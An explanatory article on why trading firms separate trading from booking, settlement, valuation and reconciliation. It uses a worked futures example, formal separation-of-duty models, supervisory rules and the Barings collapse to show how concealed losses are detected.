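# Segregation of front-office and back-office duties in trading firms

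## What happens to a trade after it is made, and who does each step?

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out an improper act and conceal it. In an ordinary office, for example, the clerk who orders printer paper does not also sign the cheque for it. In a trading firm, which may be a bank, a hedge fund or a company that trades with its own money, some people make trades and others record, settle and value them, so that nobody who takes a position also controls the record of it. A trade takes seconds to make, but the work that follows can go on for months and usually involves several departments.

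The front office consists of the people who make trades and their direct managers, and their pay depends on the profit. The middle office checks trade records, positions and daily results. The back office confirms trades with the other party (the counterparty), settles them, and reconciles the firm's records with records kept elsewhere. Traders tend to call the middle and back office together "operations". Product control, a group of finance staff, verifies the profit and loss that a trading desk reports and the positions that produced it. A trading assistant is an operations employee who books trades for particular traders and does the first checks on those trades.

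Firms differ on what counts as the middle office, and so do their supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual*, a handbook for US bank examiners, uses "back office" in a section dated April 2003 for a range of units, including accounting and risk management, and treats the middle office as a part that some institutions have split off. Draft guidelines from European banking supervisors, as described by the trade publication A-Team Insight, listed the back office, middle office, finance, risk management, compliance and internal audit as separate control functions. A job title is therefore a poor guide to what someone does. The only fixed feature of the middle office in the Federal Reserve's account is that it is separate from dealing, as the back office is.

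### The trade: 100 index futures at 5,000

Suppose a trader buys 100 futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies, at a price of 5,000. A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a set later date at a price agreed now. A stock index cannot be physically delivered, so index futures settle in cash. One side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the level of the index at the end. The exchange Eurex lists these futures, and each index point is worth €10 per contract. A one-point move makes or loses €1,000 on 100 contracts. The position has the same exposure as €5 million of shares (100 contracts × 5,000 points × €10).

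The trader's firm deposits collateral rather than paying €5 million. Once the exchange has matched a buyer with a seller, a clearing house becomes the counterparty to both and protects itself by collecting margin, which Eurex Clearing's *Margining process* defines as the funds or securities that a member must deposit as collateral for a position. Initial margin covers losses that may occur in the days the clearing house would need to close out a failed member's positions. Variation margin covers gains and losses that have already occurred, which the clearing house calculates each day and settles in cash. A firm that is not a member of the clearing house deals through a broker that is, and the broker passes on the demand for margin.

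Variation margin also helps firms control their trading desks, because every day an outside company with no stake in the trader's bonus calculates the gain or loss on the trader's position and asks for any money owed.

### Execution and booking

Before buying, the trader checks that the purchase is within the firm's limits on market risk and counterparty exposure. Then the trader sends the order, the exchange finds a seller, and both sides have a binding contract. The exchange has a record of the trade that nobody in the trader's firm wrote.

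Booking a trade means entering it in the firm's own systems, which then count it in positions, risk and profit. An unbooked trade still binds the firm, but its managers cannot see it. The entry gives the date and time, the instrument, the amount, the price, the counterparty and the settlement date. Germany's current rules for banks, *MaRisk* (2026), issued by the national financial supervisor, BaFin, require the trader to record a trade immediately. A trader who enters trades directly must be able to do so only under their own identification, and the system must supply the date, the time and a running number, none of which the trader can alter.

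Who enters a trade into the computer system varies. The Federal Reserve manual's chapters on front-office work, which date from 1998, describe two arrangements. In one, the trader fills in a ticket by hand and someone carries it to the back office. In the other, the front office enters the details on a screen and the back office verifies them before final acceptance. Where traders have assistants, an assistant may enter the details.

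Verification before acceptance applies the maker-checker rule, or four-eyes principle, under which one person enters a transaction and another approves it before it takes effect. Banks use the rule well beyond new trades, for instance for payments. How much it catches depends on what the checker can examine. A checker who compares the screen with the trader's own ticket will find typing errors, but will also approve a fictitious trade, meaning one that no outside party ever made, if the two match. The checker needs evidence from outside the firm to detect a fictitious trade of this kind.

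### Confirmation

During confirmation, someone other than the trader gets the other party's agreement on a trade's terms, which gives the firm outside evidence of them. When two firms trade directly with each other ("over the counter"), each back office sends the other a statement of the terms and compares the statement it receives with the one it sent.

The Federal Reserve wants incoming confirmations to go to a department that is independent of the trading room, and it describes a fraud to explain why. A trader makes a contract, mails the original confirmation to the counterparty and destroys the firm's copies. The fraud works only if the counterparty's confirmation comes back to the trader, who destroys that too, leaving the firm with a position that appears nowhere in its books. To close the position, the trader makes an offsetting contract, then writes a ticket for the old one and submits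 both tickets together, so that the position comes out at zero.

BaFin requires the back office to chase missing confirmations at once. If it cannot obtain one, the bank must verify by other means that the trade exists. As an exception, two firms with a master agreement may agree that silence counts as consent after a deadline. This is safe only if the back office, not the trader, sends the confirmation, because a counterparty that never received it would also be silent.

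The 100 futures need no confirmation letter. The exchange made the trade only after checking that the two orders agreed, and BaFin lets a bank skip confirmation where a system matches the details in this way. Operations staff only have to compare the firm's booking with the trade record from the broker or the clearing house.

### Settlement, and a fall of 100 points

Settlement is the exchange of what each side owes. A share purchase settles once, when the buyer receives the shares and the seller receives the money. A future settles partly each day, through variation margin, and finally when it expires.

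Suppose the trader bought 100 contracts at 5,000 in the morning and the market then fell. Eurex sets the daily settlement price of the nearest contract at the volume-weighted average price of trades in the minute before 17:30, provided there were more than five. If that price is 4,900, the position has lost 100 points, or €100,000 (100 points × €10 × 100 contracts), which the clearing house collects in cash. The Spanish clearing house, for example, debits the account of the member's payment agent the day after the trade, according to BME Clearing's *Cash Settlement Concepts*. Eurex Clearing also reserves the right to debit members during the trading day, so it may demand money after a sharp fall before the market has closed. The next day's calculation starts from 4,900, so no payment is due if the price stays there.

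Back-office staff check the demand for margin against the firm's own position and release the payment. The trader should have no power to do this. The Federal Reserve lists control over margin payments among the powers that a person who executes trades should not have, along with authority to sign confirmations, reconcile records or clear transactions. BaFin is slightly less strict and allows trading staff to hold signing powers over payment accounts, but only jointly with someone from outside trading.

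### Reconciliation and breaks

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree. According to the textbook *Clearing and Settlement of Derivatives*, processing futures mainly involves margin and the ability to reconcile open positions with the clearing house, the broker and the client. The outside record is typically a daily statement. The statement that the broker WH SelfInvest sends its customers, for example, lists each position held overnight, the customer's entry price, the exchange's official settlement price and the running profit or loss. Operations staff compare such a statement with the firm's own books and look for differences.

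A difference that someone must explain is called a break. It can come from an innocent booking error. For example, Eurex lists a "micro" version of the same future, on the same index, worth €1 a point instead of €10. If someone books the 100 futures under the micro contract's code, the quantity and the price both look right on the screen. But the firm's records now show a loss of €10,000 while the clearing house is asking for €100,000, and the €90,000 difference is a break. Correcting the code fixes it. A break caused by wrongdoing looks much the same on the day it appears, so it matters who investigates it.

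The Federal Reserve wants the person who reconciles accounts to be independent of the person who enters the trades. It also wants every discrepancy logged with the terms of the trade, the disputed items and how they were resolved, and a senior operations officer to review the log regularly. If two confirmations differ by a small amount, its manual allows the back office to give the trader a copy to resolve with the counterparty, since the two probably speak every day, but the back office must still follow up. This is practical, but it also lets traders explain discrepancies in their own trades. BaFin makes a unit independent of trading responsible for resolving all discrepancies, and wants an escalation procedure for those that nobody can plausibly explain.

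BaFin also extends reconciliation to a bank's dormant portfolios, suspense accounts and "dummy" counterparties, which are placeholders for a real name. No outside firm sends a statement for a placeholder, so an entry recorded there can remain for a long time without conflicting with any outside record.

### Daily valuation and the profit report

Somebody must also value the position. Traders revalue their positions throughout the day to manage them, and control staff do it once a day for the accounts. The Federal Reserve wants the prices used in the accounts to come from sources independent of the trader. This is easy for index futures because the exchange publishes the settlement price, and the margin call provides a second check. It is much harder for contracts that rarely trade, since the trader may be the only person with a view of the price.

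Product control then calculates the desk's daily profit and loss. The trader usually has an estimate already, and product control has to resolve any material gap between that estimate and its own figure. It also has to explain the result. In this case, the desk held 100 contracts, the price fell 100 points, and each point was worth €10. The Federal Reserve insists that official reporting should not be based on traders' own calculations, and it expects the figures to go at least daily to managers who supervise trading but do not trade.

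The €100,000 loss now appears in three places: the clearing house's margin demand, the firm's position record (100 contracts bought at 5,000 and now worth 4,900), and the profit report. These are closer to two separate checks than three, because product control calculates the profit report from the position record, so an error in the record also appears in the report. Suppose the trader books a fictitious sale of 100 futures at 5,000. The firm's recorded position drops to zero and the loss disappears from the profit report, so the two documents still agree. The clearing house has no record of the sale and still demands €100,000. Whether the firm discovers the loss depends on whether the person who pays that demand, or the person who reconciles it, asks why a desk with no recorded position is losing money.

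### What automation has merged

On a modern futures desk, much of this is automated. The exchange matches the orders and a data feed can carry the trade into the firm's books, so execution, booking and confirmation happen almost at once. The BaFin rules, reissued in June 2026, let banks drop some manual steps. Automatic matching can replace confirmation. If the trade data pass automatically to the settlement staff and the trader has no further chance to interfere with them, a bank may drop its checks that the paperwork is complete and that the trader's details are correct. For trades made on an exchange, it may also drop the check that the price was in line with the market. Each of these exemptions applies only where something other than the trader's word establishes the facts.

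Other steps still need a person. Someone outside trading must control every change to a booked trade and every cancellation, and BaFin tells banks to watch whether corrections and cancellations cluster around particular employees or trades. Software can report a break, but a person has to find out why the two numbers differ and judge whether the explanation is believable. The Federal Reserve long ago cautioned bank managers against a false sense of security about automated systems, because programming changes, new kinds of contract and poorly tested software can all introduce errors. It does not accept automated reporting as a substitute for reconciliation. If a feed carries the wrong contract code, for example, the error will recur every day until someone compares the result with the broker's statement.

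## Why should the person who trades not also book, settle or value the trade?

A trader who also keeps the firm's records can hide a loss with one false entry. The 100 futures were bought at 5,000 and worth 4,900 at the close, but the fictitious sale at 5,000 removed both the position and the €100,000 loss from the firm's reports. The clearing house still demands the money, but this exposes the trader only if a colleague sees the demand. If the trader can also make the payment, nobody else has a reason to ask what it is for.

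Hiding a loss also lets it grow. Suppose the trader buys another 100 futures at 4,900. The average purchase price is now 4,950, so the trader breaks even if the index rises 50 points, rather than 100. If it falls another 100 points instead, the total loss is €300,000. A trader who shares in profits but never repays losses may think this gamble worthwhile, and managers cannot stop it while their reports show no position.

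Separation also catches honest mistakes. Someone who misreads a contract code while booking a trade may well misread it again while checking the entry. A colleague who starts from the broker's statement is less likely to repeat the error.

### Four functions and their combinations

Accountants usually divide the handling of a transaction into four functions, and ideally a different person performs each. Authorising means committing the firm, which a trader does by sending an order. Recording means entering the trade and its value in the books. Custody means controlling the firm's cash, securities or collateral, which for the 100 futures is the power to release the margin payment. Verifying means comparing the firm's records with other evidence, as operations staff do in confirmation and reconciliation.

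The table takes each pair of functions and shows what one person could do with both, assuming that honest colleagues perform the other two.

| Functions one person combines | What that person could do | Evidence that would still reach a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and recording | Buy 100 futures, then book a fictitious sale that hides the position and the loss | The clearing house's demand for €100,000 |
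| Authorising and holding assets | Buy 100 futures, tell nobody, and pay the €100,000 margin personally | The broker's statement, with 100 contracts that the firm's books lack |
| Authorising and verifying | Buy 100 futures, tell nobody, and sign off the mismatch with the broker's statement as a known error | The clearing house's demand for €100,000 |
| Recording and holding assets | Enter a margin call that the clearing house never made, and send €100,000 to a private account | The clearing house's statement, which shows no such call |
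| Recording and verifying | Delete a losing trade as a favour to the trader, then sign off the reconciliation | The clearing house's demand for €100,000 |
| Holding assets and verifying | Send the €100,000 margin payment to a private account, then sign off the bank reconciliation | A complaint from the clearing house, which never received the money |

A firm can therefore survive one bad combination of duties, as long as the colleague in the last column looks at the evidence and asks about it. Each further function the same person takes on removes some of that evidence. At Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, one man ran both trading and settlement in the Singapore office.

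Valuing a trade is part of recording it, and checking the value is part of verifying it. Suppose the position is a private contract of the same size as the 100 futures, but it rarely trades, has no published price, and the two parties exchange no collateral on it. If the true value has fallen to 4,900 and the trader reports 4,980, the books show a loss of €20,000 instead of €100,000. Confirmation and reconciliation would not find the hidden €80,000, because the position and the counterparty are real. Only someone who gets a price from a source other than the trader could find it.

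### Formal versions of the rule

As firms moved their records onto computers, computer scientists had to state the rule precisely enough for software to enforce it. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace the idea in computer security to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who called it "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder credited a colleague, Roger Needham, with observing that a lock with two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock with one. When two people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

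A trading firm needs accurate records as well as controls on access. In a 1987 paper on the security of commercial data, David Clark and David Wilson proposed two mechanisms for keeping records accurate. The first, the "well-formed transaction", keeps a firm's records consistent with one another. For example, software can accept a sale only if it also updates the position and the profit. The second, separation of duties, keeps the records consistent with the outside world. Clark and Wilson reasoned that a computer has no sensors to check what really happened, so the firm has to check indirectly, by giving each part of an operation to a different person.

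The fictitious sale shows why a firm needs both mechanisms. The internal records of the sale all agree with one another, so the firm can discover that they are false only by comparing them with evidence from outside the firm.

Clark and Wilson used the example of buying goods, which involves ordering them, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising the payment. Li and colleagues point out that a firm may not need a different person for each step, since little harm follows if whoever placed the order also records the invoice. They suggest requiring at least three people for the four steps and forbidding anyone to both place an order and authorise payment for it.

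The general rule requires at least k different users for any task that needs n permissions. Write P(u) for the set of permissions that user u holds, and p₁, …, pₙ for the permissions that the task needs. The rule holds if, for every group of k − 1 users, the combined set P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) lacks at least one of p₁, …, pₙ. No group smaller than k can then complete the task alone, so k is the smallest number of people who would have to conspire to commit a fraud.

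In a small firm, hiding a loss on futures might require four permissions: to trade, to book, to pay margin and to reconcile. Anna trades and books, while Ben pays margin and reconciles. Neither holds all four permissions, so the rule holds for k = 2, but it fails for k = 3 because together they hold all four. The firm then hires Clara and transfers reconciliation from Ben to her. The rule now holds for k = 3 because Anna and Ben cannot reconcile, Anna and Clara cannot pay margin, and Ben and Clara cannot trade.

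Anna can still book a fictitious sale, because the rule concerns how many people a complete fraud needs and does not forbid any particular pair of permissions. Moving booking to Ben would let him invent a margin call and pay it to himself, and moving it to Clara would let her alter a trade and approve the result. With three people and four functions, somebody always holds two, so a firm needs at least four people to avoid every combination in the table. A firm with fewer has to choose which combination to accept. Trading firms usually start by taking every other function away from the trader, because the trader can lose the most money and gains the most from hiding losses. They then divide booking, payment and reconciliation among the operations staff as well as they can.

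Checking the rule is easy when k is small. For k = 2, software checks each employee's permissions in turn. For k = 3, it checks every pair of employees, and a firm of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs. For k = 4, the same firm has about 166 million groups of three to check, which a computer can still manage. Li and colleagues proved that the problem is intractable in general, but the difficulty comes from large values of k, which a trading firm has little reason to use.

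Most systems attach permissions to roles, such as "trader" or "settlement clerk", and forbid anyone to hold certain roles together. Li and colleagues warn against confusing this mechanism with its purpose. Suppose a bank forbids anyone to be both a trader and a settlement clerk, but also has a "system support" role that can enter trades and release payments. One support employee could then do both without breaking the ban. The bank has to check what each role permits, and check again whenever someone changes a role's permissions.

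Separation can also fail when people change roles. Li and colleagues describe an employee who places an order, loses permission to place orders, and then gains permission to authorise payments. He can now approve payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, a trader who moves to the settlement department on Monday could settle his own trades from Friday. One remedy is for the system to record who performed each step of a transaction and block that person from performing the next step. Computer scientists call this dynamic separation, as opposed to static separation, which fixes in advance what each person may do.

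Dynamic separation is more flexible, since two employees can each enter payments and approve the other's. Nash and Poland described a commercial product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that followed a sensible policy including separation of duties but failed to meet Clark and Wilson's rules. Their example is a reason not to judge a system by any one formal model. But some software described as dynamic only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. As Li and colleagues note, the user can log out, log in again under the other role, and finish the job alone.

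### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

Checks done by different people are not necessarily independent. Two checks are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has two checks on every trade and each misses 10% of frauds. If the checks are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of frauds.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a shared cause. For example, the person who reconciles positions and the person who reviews the profit report may both ask the trader about anything odd, and both believe the answer. Out of 1,000 frauds:

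- The shared cause defeats both checks in 50.
- In the other 950, each check still misses 50 for reasons of its own. The two sets of misses overlap by chance in about 50 × 50 ÷ 950 = 2.6 cases.
- Both checks therefore miss about 52.6 frauds, or 5.3%.

Each check is as good as before, but the firm now misses more than five times as many frauds. Adding a third check in which staff also rely on the trader's explanation lowers the combined miss rate only from 5.3% to about 5.0%, because all three checks still miss the 50 frauds with the shared cause. Ten such checks would still miss 5%. If the firm keeps its two checks and removes the shared cause, so that each misses 10% independently, the combined rate falls to 1%. Adding a third check that also missed 10%, but independently of the first two, would cut the rate from 5.3% to about 0.5%.

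A firm that wants to improve its controls should look for anything that could make several of them fail together. The most obvious cause is that they all rely on the trader's word. Controls can also fail together if they share data, as when the profit report depends on the position record, or if one manager can tell both the reconciliation team and the profit reviewers to stop asking questions. A surge in trading can have the same effect by leaving every team short of time on the same day.

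The arithmetic probably overstates how well real controls work, because it treats frauds as if they occurred at random. A fraudster who knows that the firm never chases confirmations for a certain kind of trade will invent trades of that kind, so a check that catches 90% of ordinary errors may catch none of the fictitious trades. Outside evidence is valuable because the trader has much less power to shape it. For example, a clearing house's demand for €100,000 does not depend on what the trader has told colleagues.

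### Collusion, pay and promotion

All of these calculations assume that the checker wants to find the fraud. If the trader can persuade the checker to stay silent, the firm loses the protection of separating their duties. The French economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986 with a model of an owner, a worker, and a supervisor whom the owner employs to watch the worker.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker would prefer to hide. The supervisor can conceal the proof but cannot forge it, and the worker will offer a bribe to have it concealed. The owner can prevent the deal by making sure the supervisor earns at least as much by reporting the proof as the worker would offer for silence. This reward costs the owner money even if no bribe is ever paid, because without it the bribe would work.

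Suppose a trader would lose a €200,000 bonus if a reconciliation clerk reported the fictitious sale. The trader would pay up to that amount for the clerk's silence. An open payment is risky, so the trader may have to offer a less direct favour, such as a recommendation or help with a job, which might be worth only half as much to the clerk as it costs the trader. The clerk could then gain at most €100,000. If the clerk's pay and prospects are the same whether or not they report the sale, a far smaller favour may be enough.

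The owner could offer the clerk more than €100,000 for reporting, but a reward that large might tempt the clerk to make weak accusations or let a break grow before reporting it. The model assumes that supervisors cannot invent evidence, but a real clerk might. It is usually cheaper to reduce what the trader can offer. If the head of the trading desk decides the clerk's bonus or promotion, the desk can reward silence without doing anything that looks like a bribe. If a department outside trading decides both, the trader has to find a riskier way to reward the clerk.

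A clerk who checks a desk's trades and whose bonus rises with the desk's profit has a reason to stay silent about losses, even if nobody asks them to. If the bonus is 1% of that profit, reporting a hidden loss of €100,000 costs the clerk €1,000. The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the aims of their own function, independently of the results of the business they control.

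Even with pay rules in place, back-office staff may still have reasons to do traders favours. People who work near each other often become friends, and a clerk who hopes to become a trader may not want to annoy the person who will do the hiring. A separate reporting line makes collusion harder, but the firm still has to consider who can influence the checker's career.

Compulsory leave adds another defence by giving a trader's positions to someone who did not make the trades. A trader who hides a loss usually has to keep answering questions, replacing fictitious trades before they fall due and explaining each new margin call. BaFin requires banks, depending on the size and complexity of their trading, to hand each trader's positions to another employee for at least ten consecutive trading days a year. The absent trader must have no access to those positions during that time, because a trader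 with remote access can continue the fraud.

### What supervisors require

The separation of duties is much older than modern derivatives. In 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and academics, published an influential early statement of the principle for derivatives dealers. Its report recommended that they set up market-risk and credit-risk functions independent of trading. Supervisors later extended the principle to the whole bank.

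The international standard is the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which covers all of a bank's activities. The Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, cannot make law, but national supervisors use its standards when they write and apply their own rules. Under the framework's sixth principle, banks should segregate duties appropriately and not give staff conflicting responsibilities. They should also identify and reduce potential conflicts of interest, and have someone independent monitor those that remain. The Committee still lists the framework as current. The version of its core principles in effect since April 2024, which Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) reproduces, names the framework as a reference document on internal control.

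These texts leave the details to other rules. EU law adds general duties of organisation for banks and investment firms. Under the European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance, banks should assign conflicting activities within a transaction to different people. Germany's MaRisk rules are far more specific and turn much of this into instructions for particular departments.

BaFin requires every bank under these rules to give incompatible tasks to different employees. It also requires them to clearly separate trading from risk control and settlement, up to and including the management board. The board member who runs trading therefore may not also run settlement. This keeps the checks independent, because a board member in charge of both could explain away a loss to each department or order both not to investigate it.

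Several of the detailed rules block particular ways of getting round the separation:

- *Prices away from the market.* A trader could sell the 100 futures to a friendly counterparty at 5,000 when the market is at 4,900, with a private promise to buy them back later. The loss would disappear from the books for a while, and the counterparty would confirm the sale as real. BaFin generally forbids trades on such terms. A bank that makes an exception needs documented reasons, and it must inform the responsible board member at once if a trade falls outside the permitted exceptions.
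- *Trades inside the bank.* Two desks of the same bank may trade with each other to move risk between them. No outside firm confirms such a trade, so BaFin requires the bank to apply equivalent controls.
- *Trades away from the office.* The bank must mark these trades and report them to a department independent of trading by the next business day. If some traders work at home, enough others must be present in the office.
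- *Side agreements.* The trader must record them with the other terms of the trade. The bank must also generally record traders' telephone dealings and keep the recordings for at least three months.
- *Moves between departments.* When someone leaves trading for a control department, the bank must set a suitable transition period. This addresses the problem of Bob, who gained the power to approve his own earlier order. Small banks may use other controls instead.

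BaFin also exempts a bank from separating the functions up to board level if its trading is simple in structure and small relative to its business, but the bank must still assign incompatible tasks to different employees. If a bank is too small even for that, its management must be directly involved in handling trades.

Since June 30, 2026, the German rules have applied only to banks that the European Central Bank does not supervise directly, which leaves out the country's largest banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes. The revision cut the text by about a third and replaced many detailed instructions with general principles, but BaFin kept the separation of trading from settlement. Nikolas Speer (2026), who heads banking supervision at BaFin, gave banks until January 1, 2027, to meet any requirement that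 is new to them. Investment firms that are not banks will have their own version of the rules from that date. In August, BaFin (2026) told these firms to apply the previous edition of the banks' rules until then, as far as it fits.

Britain has relied more on principles. The Independent's *Trading security* (2008) appeared in the weeks after a large trading loss at the French bank Société Générale. It reported that the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, expected banks to separate traders, risk managers and back-office staff, give them separate reporting lines, and check trades against confirmation from the outside party. The regulator regarded two consecutive weeks of holiday for traders as best practice and knew that some London banks did not insist on it. It did not make this a rule because it feared that banks would comply only formally and then cite their compliance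 in their own defence if a scandal came. BaFin, by contrast, has put the ten days into its rules.

The handbook of the present British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, contains guidance that resembles the computer scientists' rule. A firm should normally ensure that no single person has unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the firm, make payments and account for the transaction. In the notation above, n = 4 and k = 2. Taken alone, this guidance would allow a trader to hold the other three powers as long as somebody else made the payments. Such a trader could book the fictitious sale, and the firm would depend on whoever pays the margin to question it. The German rule would not allow this arrangement at a bank with substantial trading.

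## What happens when one person controls both trading and settlement?

Nick Leeson, the general manager of Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of the British merchant bank Barings, ran both its trading and its back office. Barings allowed him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, which carried little risk because he was meant to buy on one exchange whatever he sold on the other. Leeson instead made huge one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds and hid them in account 88888. The losses reached £827 million by February 27, 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The whole group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

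The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) is the official British account of the case.

### How Leeson came to run both offices

Leeson had worked in settlements in London. According to Dattatreya and Kalmijn (2006), two consultants who reviewed the case, Barings sent him to Singapore in April 1992 to set up the settlement process there. In July he also became floor manager at the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX) but kept the settlement job, so the people who processed his trades worked for him. The journalist Tony Shale reported in Euromoney that Leeson installed the back-office system himself and recruited both the floor traders and the settlements staff.

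Barings considered a separate back-office manager too expensive. Leaving Leeson in charge of both trading and settlement may also have looked fairly harmless at first. In 1992 the Singapore company only executed orders for other Barings companies and their clients, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later court case. Such customers have their own records of what they ordered. In 1993 the company began trading for its own account, so some trades no longer had a customer who could notice a mistake, but Barings kept Leeson in charge of both functions.

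James Bax, who ran Barings in Singapore, was uneasy from the start. On March 25, 1992, he warned in a memo that the bank was "in danger of setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous". The memo came to light after the collapse, in the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995).

### What the combination let him do

Leeson held all four functions that accountants try to divide. He traded, controlled the accounting entries, signed cheques and approved the reconciliations. According to *Not Just One Man*, a book chapter that draws on the official inquiry, he also had the final say on confirmations and the position reports sent to London.

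Leeson's control of the records let him turn losses into profits in the firm's books. He did this mainly through cross trades, in which an exchange member acts as both buyer and seller by matching two of its own accounts at the market price. Leeson crossed trades between account 88888 and the accounts for his official business, then told the settlements staff to change the prices in the books. On January 26, 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei futures at 18,210 on the exchange floor, but the books showed an average price of 18,378. The extra 168 points gave the official account about ¥1.37 billion in profit and charged the same amount to 88888. Any trader at the exchange could have made the cross trade, but changing the recorded price afterwards required control of the back office.

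In 1994 he reported a profit of £28.5 million and actually lost £185 million.

Leeson also controlled what other people could see of account 88888. In July 1992 he had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, reported from a confidential document prepared for the bank's administrators that the Singapore system printed two copies of each customer statement, and that Leeson told staff to shred the office copy for 88888 and give him the other. At the end of most months Leeson arranged accounting entries that brought the account close to zero, usually by inventing a debt that an outside firm owed Barings. Staff reversed the entries the next day, or later if Leeson was out of the office.

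Leeson couldn't invent cash, however, and SIMEX required margin payments. At first he used customers' money, because the exchange required the Singapore company to collect more margin from its customers than it had to deposit. By early 1994 this was not enough, and he began asking London for dollars without linking them to any particular customer. The requests came in round sums. From November 1994 they were usually split exactly in half between clients' positions and Barings' own, because a clerk in Singapore knew the total for the day and made up the breakdown to fit. David Hughes, the manager of the treasury department in London, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had said "this cannot be right". London still paid, and in January and February 1995 the London and Tokyo offices sent Singapore US$835 million.

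### The internal audit of August 1994

Six months before the collapse, Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office and identified the problem. Leeson's responsibility for both offices was "an excessive concentration of powers", they wrote, and there was a significant risk that he could override the controls. They recommended that he give up four duties:

- supervising the back-office team
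- signing cheques
- signing off the reconciliation with SIMEX
- signing off the bank reconciliations

This would have left Leeson as a trader and manager, but unable to make payments, approve his own reconciliations or give orders to the clerks who kept the books. That would probably have been enough, because the clerks changed prices and shredded statements on his instructions, and a new supervisor would have had good reason to ask what account 88888 was for.

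The 24-page audit report recommended four changes, but less firmly than this list suggests. The Singapore press printed it in full after the collapse, and The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* picked out some awkward passages. Because the back office lacked senior and experienced staff, the auditors accepted that Leeson, the general manager, "must continue to take an active role" in the detailed running of both offices. They also worried about losing him to a competitor, and advised that keeping him as long as possible would maintain the bank's profitability. A manager could have used these passages to justify changing nothing.

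The auditors may also have relied on a control that did not exist. Nobody in London was fully reconciling the money that other Barings offices advanced to Singapore with the trades they had ordered. Dattatreya and Kalmijn report that an internal review at Barings nevertheless took some comfort from Singapore's trading for those offices, because they could do this reconciliation.

Simon Jones, the regional operations manager and a director of the Singapore company, told the auditors that Leeson would stop performing the four functions "with immediate effect". The auditors had also wanted a suitably experienced person to run the back office, but senior managers replied that someone in charge of treasury and risk would not have enough work to fill the week, even with some compliance work added.

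This second reply is a bad argument because the need for a supervisor depends on how much money the person would be guarding, not on how many hours the job would fill. Singapore supposedly earned almost half the group's profit in 1994, and Barings was proposing to pay Leeson a £450,000 bonus for that year. It could have afforded a supervisor even if that person sometimes had little to do.

Leeson never gave up any of the four duties, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had. One reason is that no manager considered Leeson their responsibility. Barings had a matrix structure, in which staff abroad reported both to a local manager and to a product head elsewhere. Bax believed Leeson answered to London on trading and settlement. Jones, who had promised the change, thought his role in the futures company was only administrative. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, the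 inquiry found that no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities between October 1993 and the end of 1994.

*Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) uses the administrators' documents to trace some attempts by London to find out more. In October 1994 Barings sent its group treasurer, Tony Hawes, to Singapore to question Leeson, who arranged at the last minute to be in London. In November Hawes suggested another visit, which did not take place until February. Barings asked an executive to move to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined, and Leeson stayed in charge. Around the turn of the year, Hawes pointed out that someone still had to reconcile the client loans, and Barings gave that job to Jones and Leeson.

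Bax did not accept until early February 1995 that someone else should take over part of Leeson's responsibility for settlements. The hidden losses stood at £208 million at the end of 1994, so about three-quarters of the final £827 million came in the next two months. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses in December.

In 2002 an accountants' disciplinary tribunal severely reprimanded Jones for his part in the collapse and ordered him to pay £5,000 in costs, as Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002) reported.

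### Why the external auditors were satisfied

Coopers & Lybrand Singapore, the company's external auditor for 1994, concluded that the company's controls were satisfactory. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that this conclusion was "not easy to reconcile" with the lack of segregation (Hansard, 1995). Coopers came close to finding the fraud in early 1995, when its staff asked about US$83 million that the American firm Spear, Leeds & Kellogg apparently owed to Barings. This was one of the debts Leeson had invented. He forged a confirmation and faxed it to the auditors from his home, with the names "Nick and Lisa" in the line at the top of the page.

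A different firm, Deloitte & Touche, had audited the accounts for 1992 and 1993, and the Singapore company later sued it for negligence. In 2003 the judge held that the dual role was usual for small brokers in Singapore and raised the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. His ruling is the best argument that the arrangement was not so outrageous at the time. Singapore's own inspectors had disagreed, calling the separation of trading and settlement "a fundamental principle of internal control" in a passage that the South China Morning Post quoted.

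The judge, though, was considering what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, while the inspectors were considering how a bank should organise itself. An auditor may reasonably be unsurprised by an arrangement it sees at many small clients, but the arrangement can still be unsafe, particularly for a company that has started to trade with its parent's money.

The ruling also explains how a competent auditor could miss the account. The judge accepted that Deloitte could assume an account with a zero balance had no open positions. Leeson controlled the balance and made sure it was zero on the days the auditors checked. The judge did find Deloitte negligent on two narrower points. First, Leeson had recorded a payment as arriving on September 30, 1992, when it reached the bank on October 1, and the auditors accepted his explanation without looking further. Second, the 1993 balance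 sheet showed SIMEX owing the company more margin than the company held for its customers. The customer figure should have been the larger one, because the company had to collect more from customers than it deposited. The excess was margin on positions that belonged to no customer.

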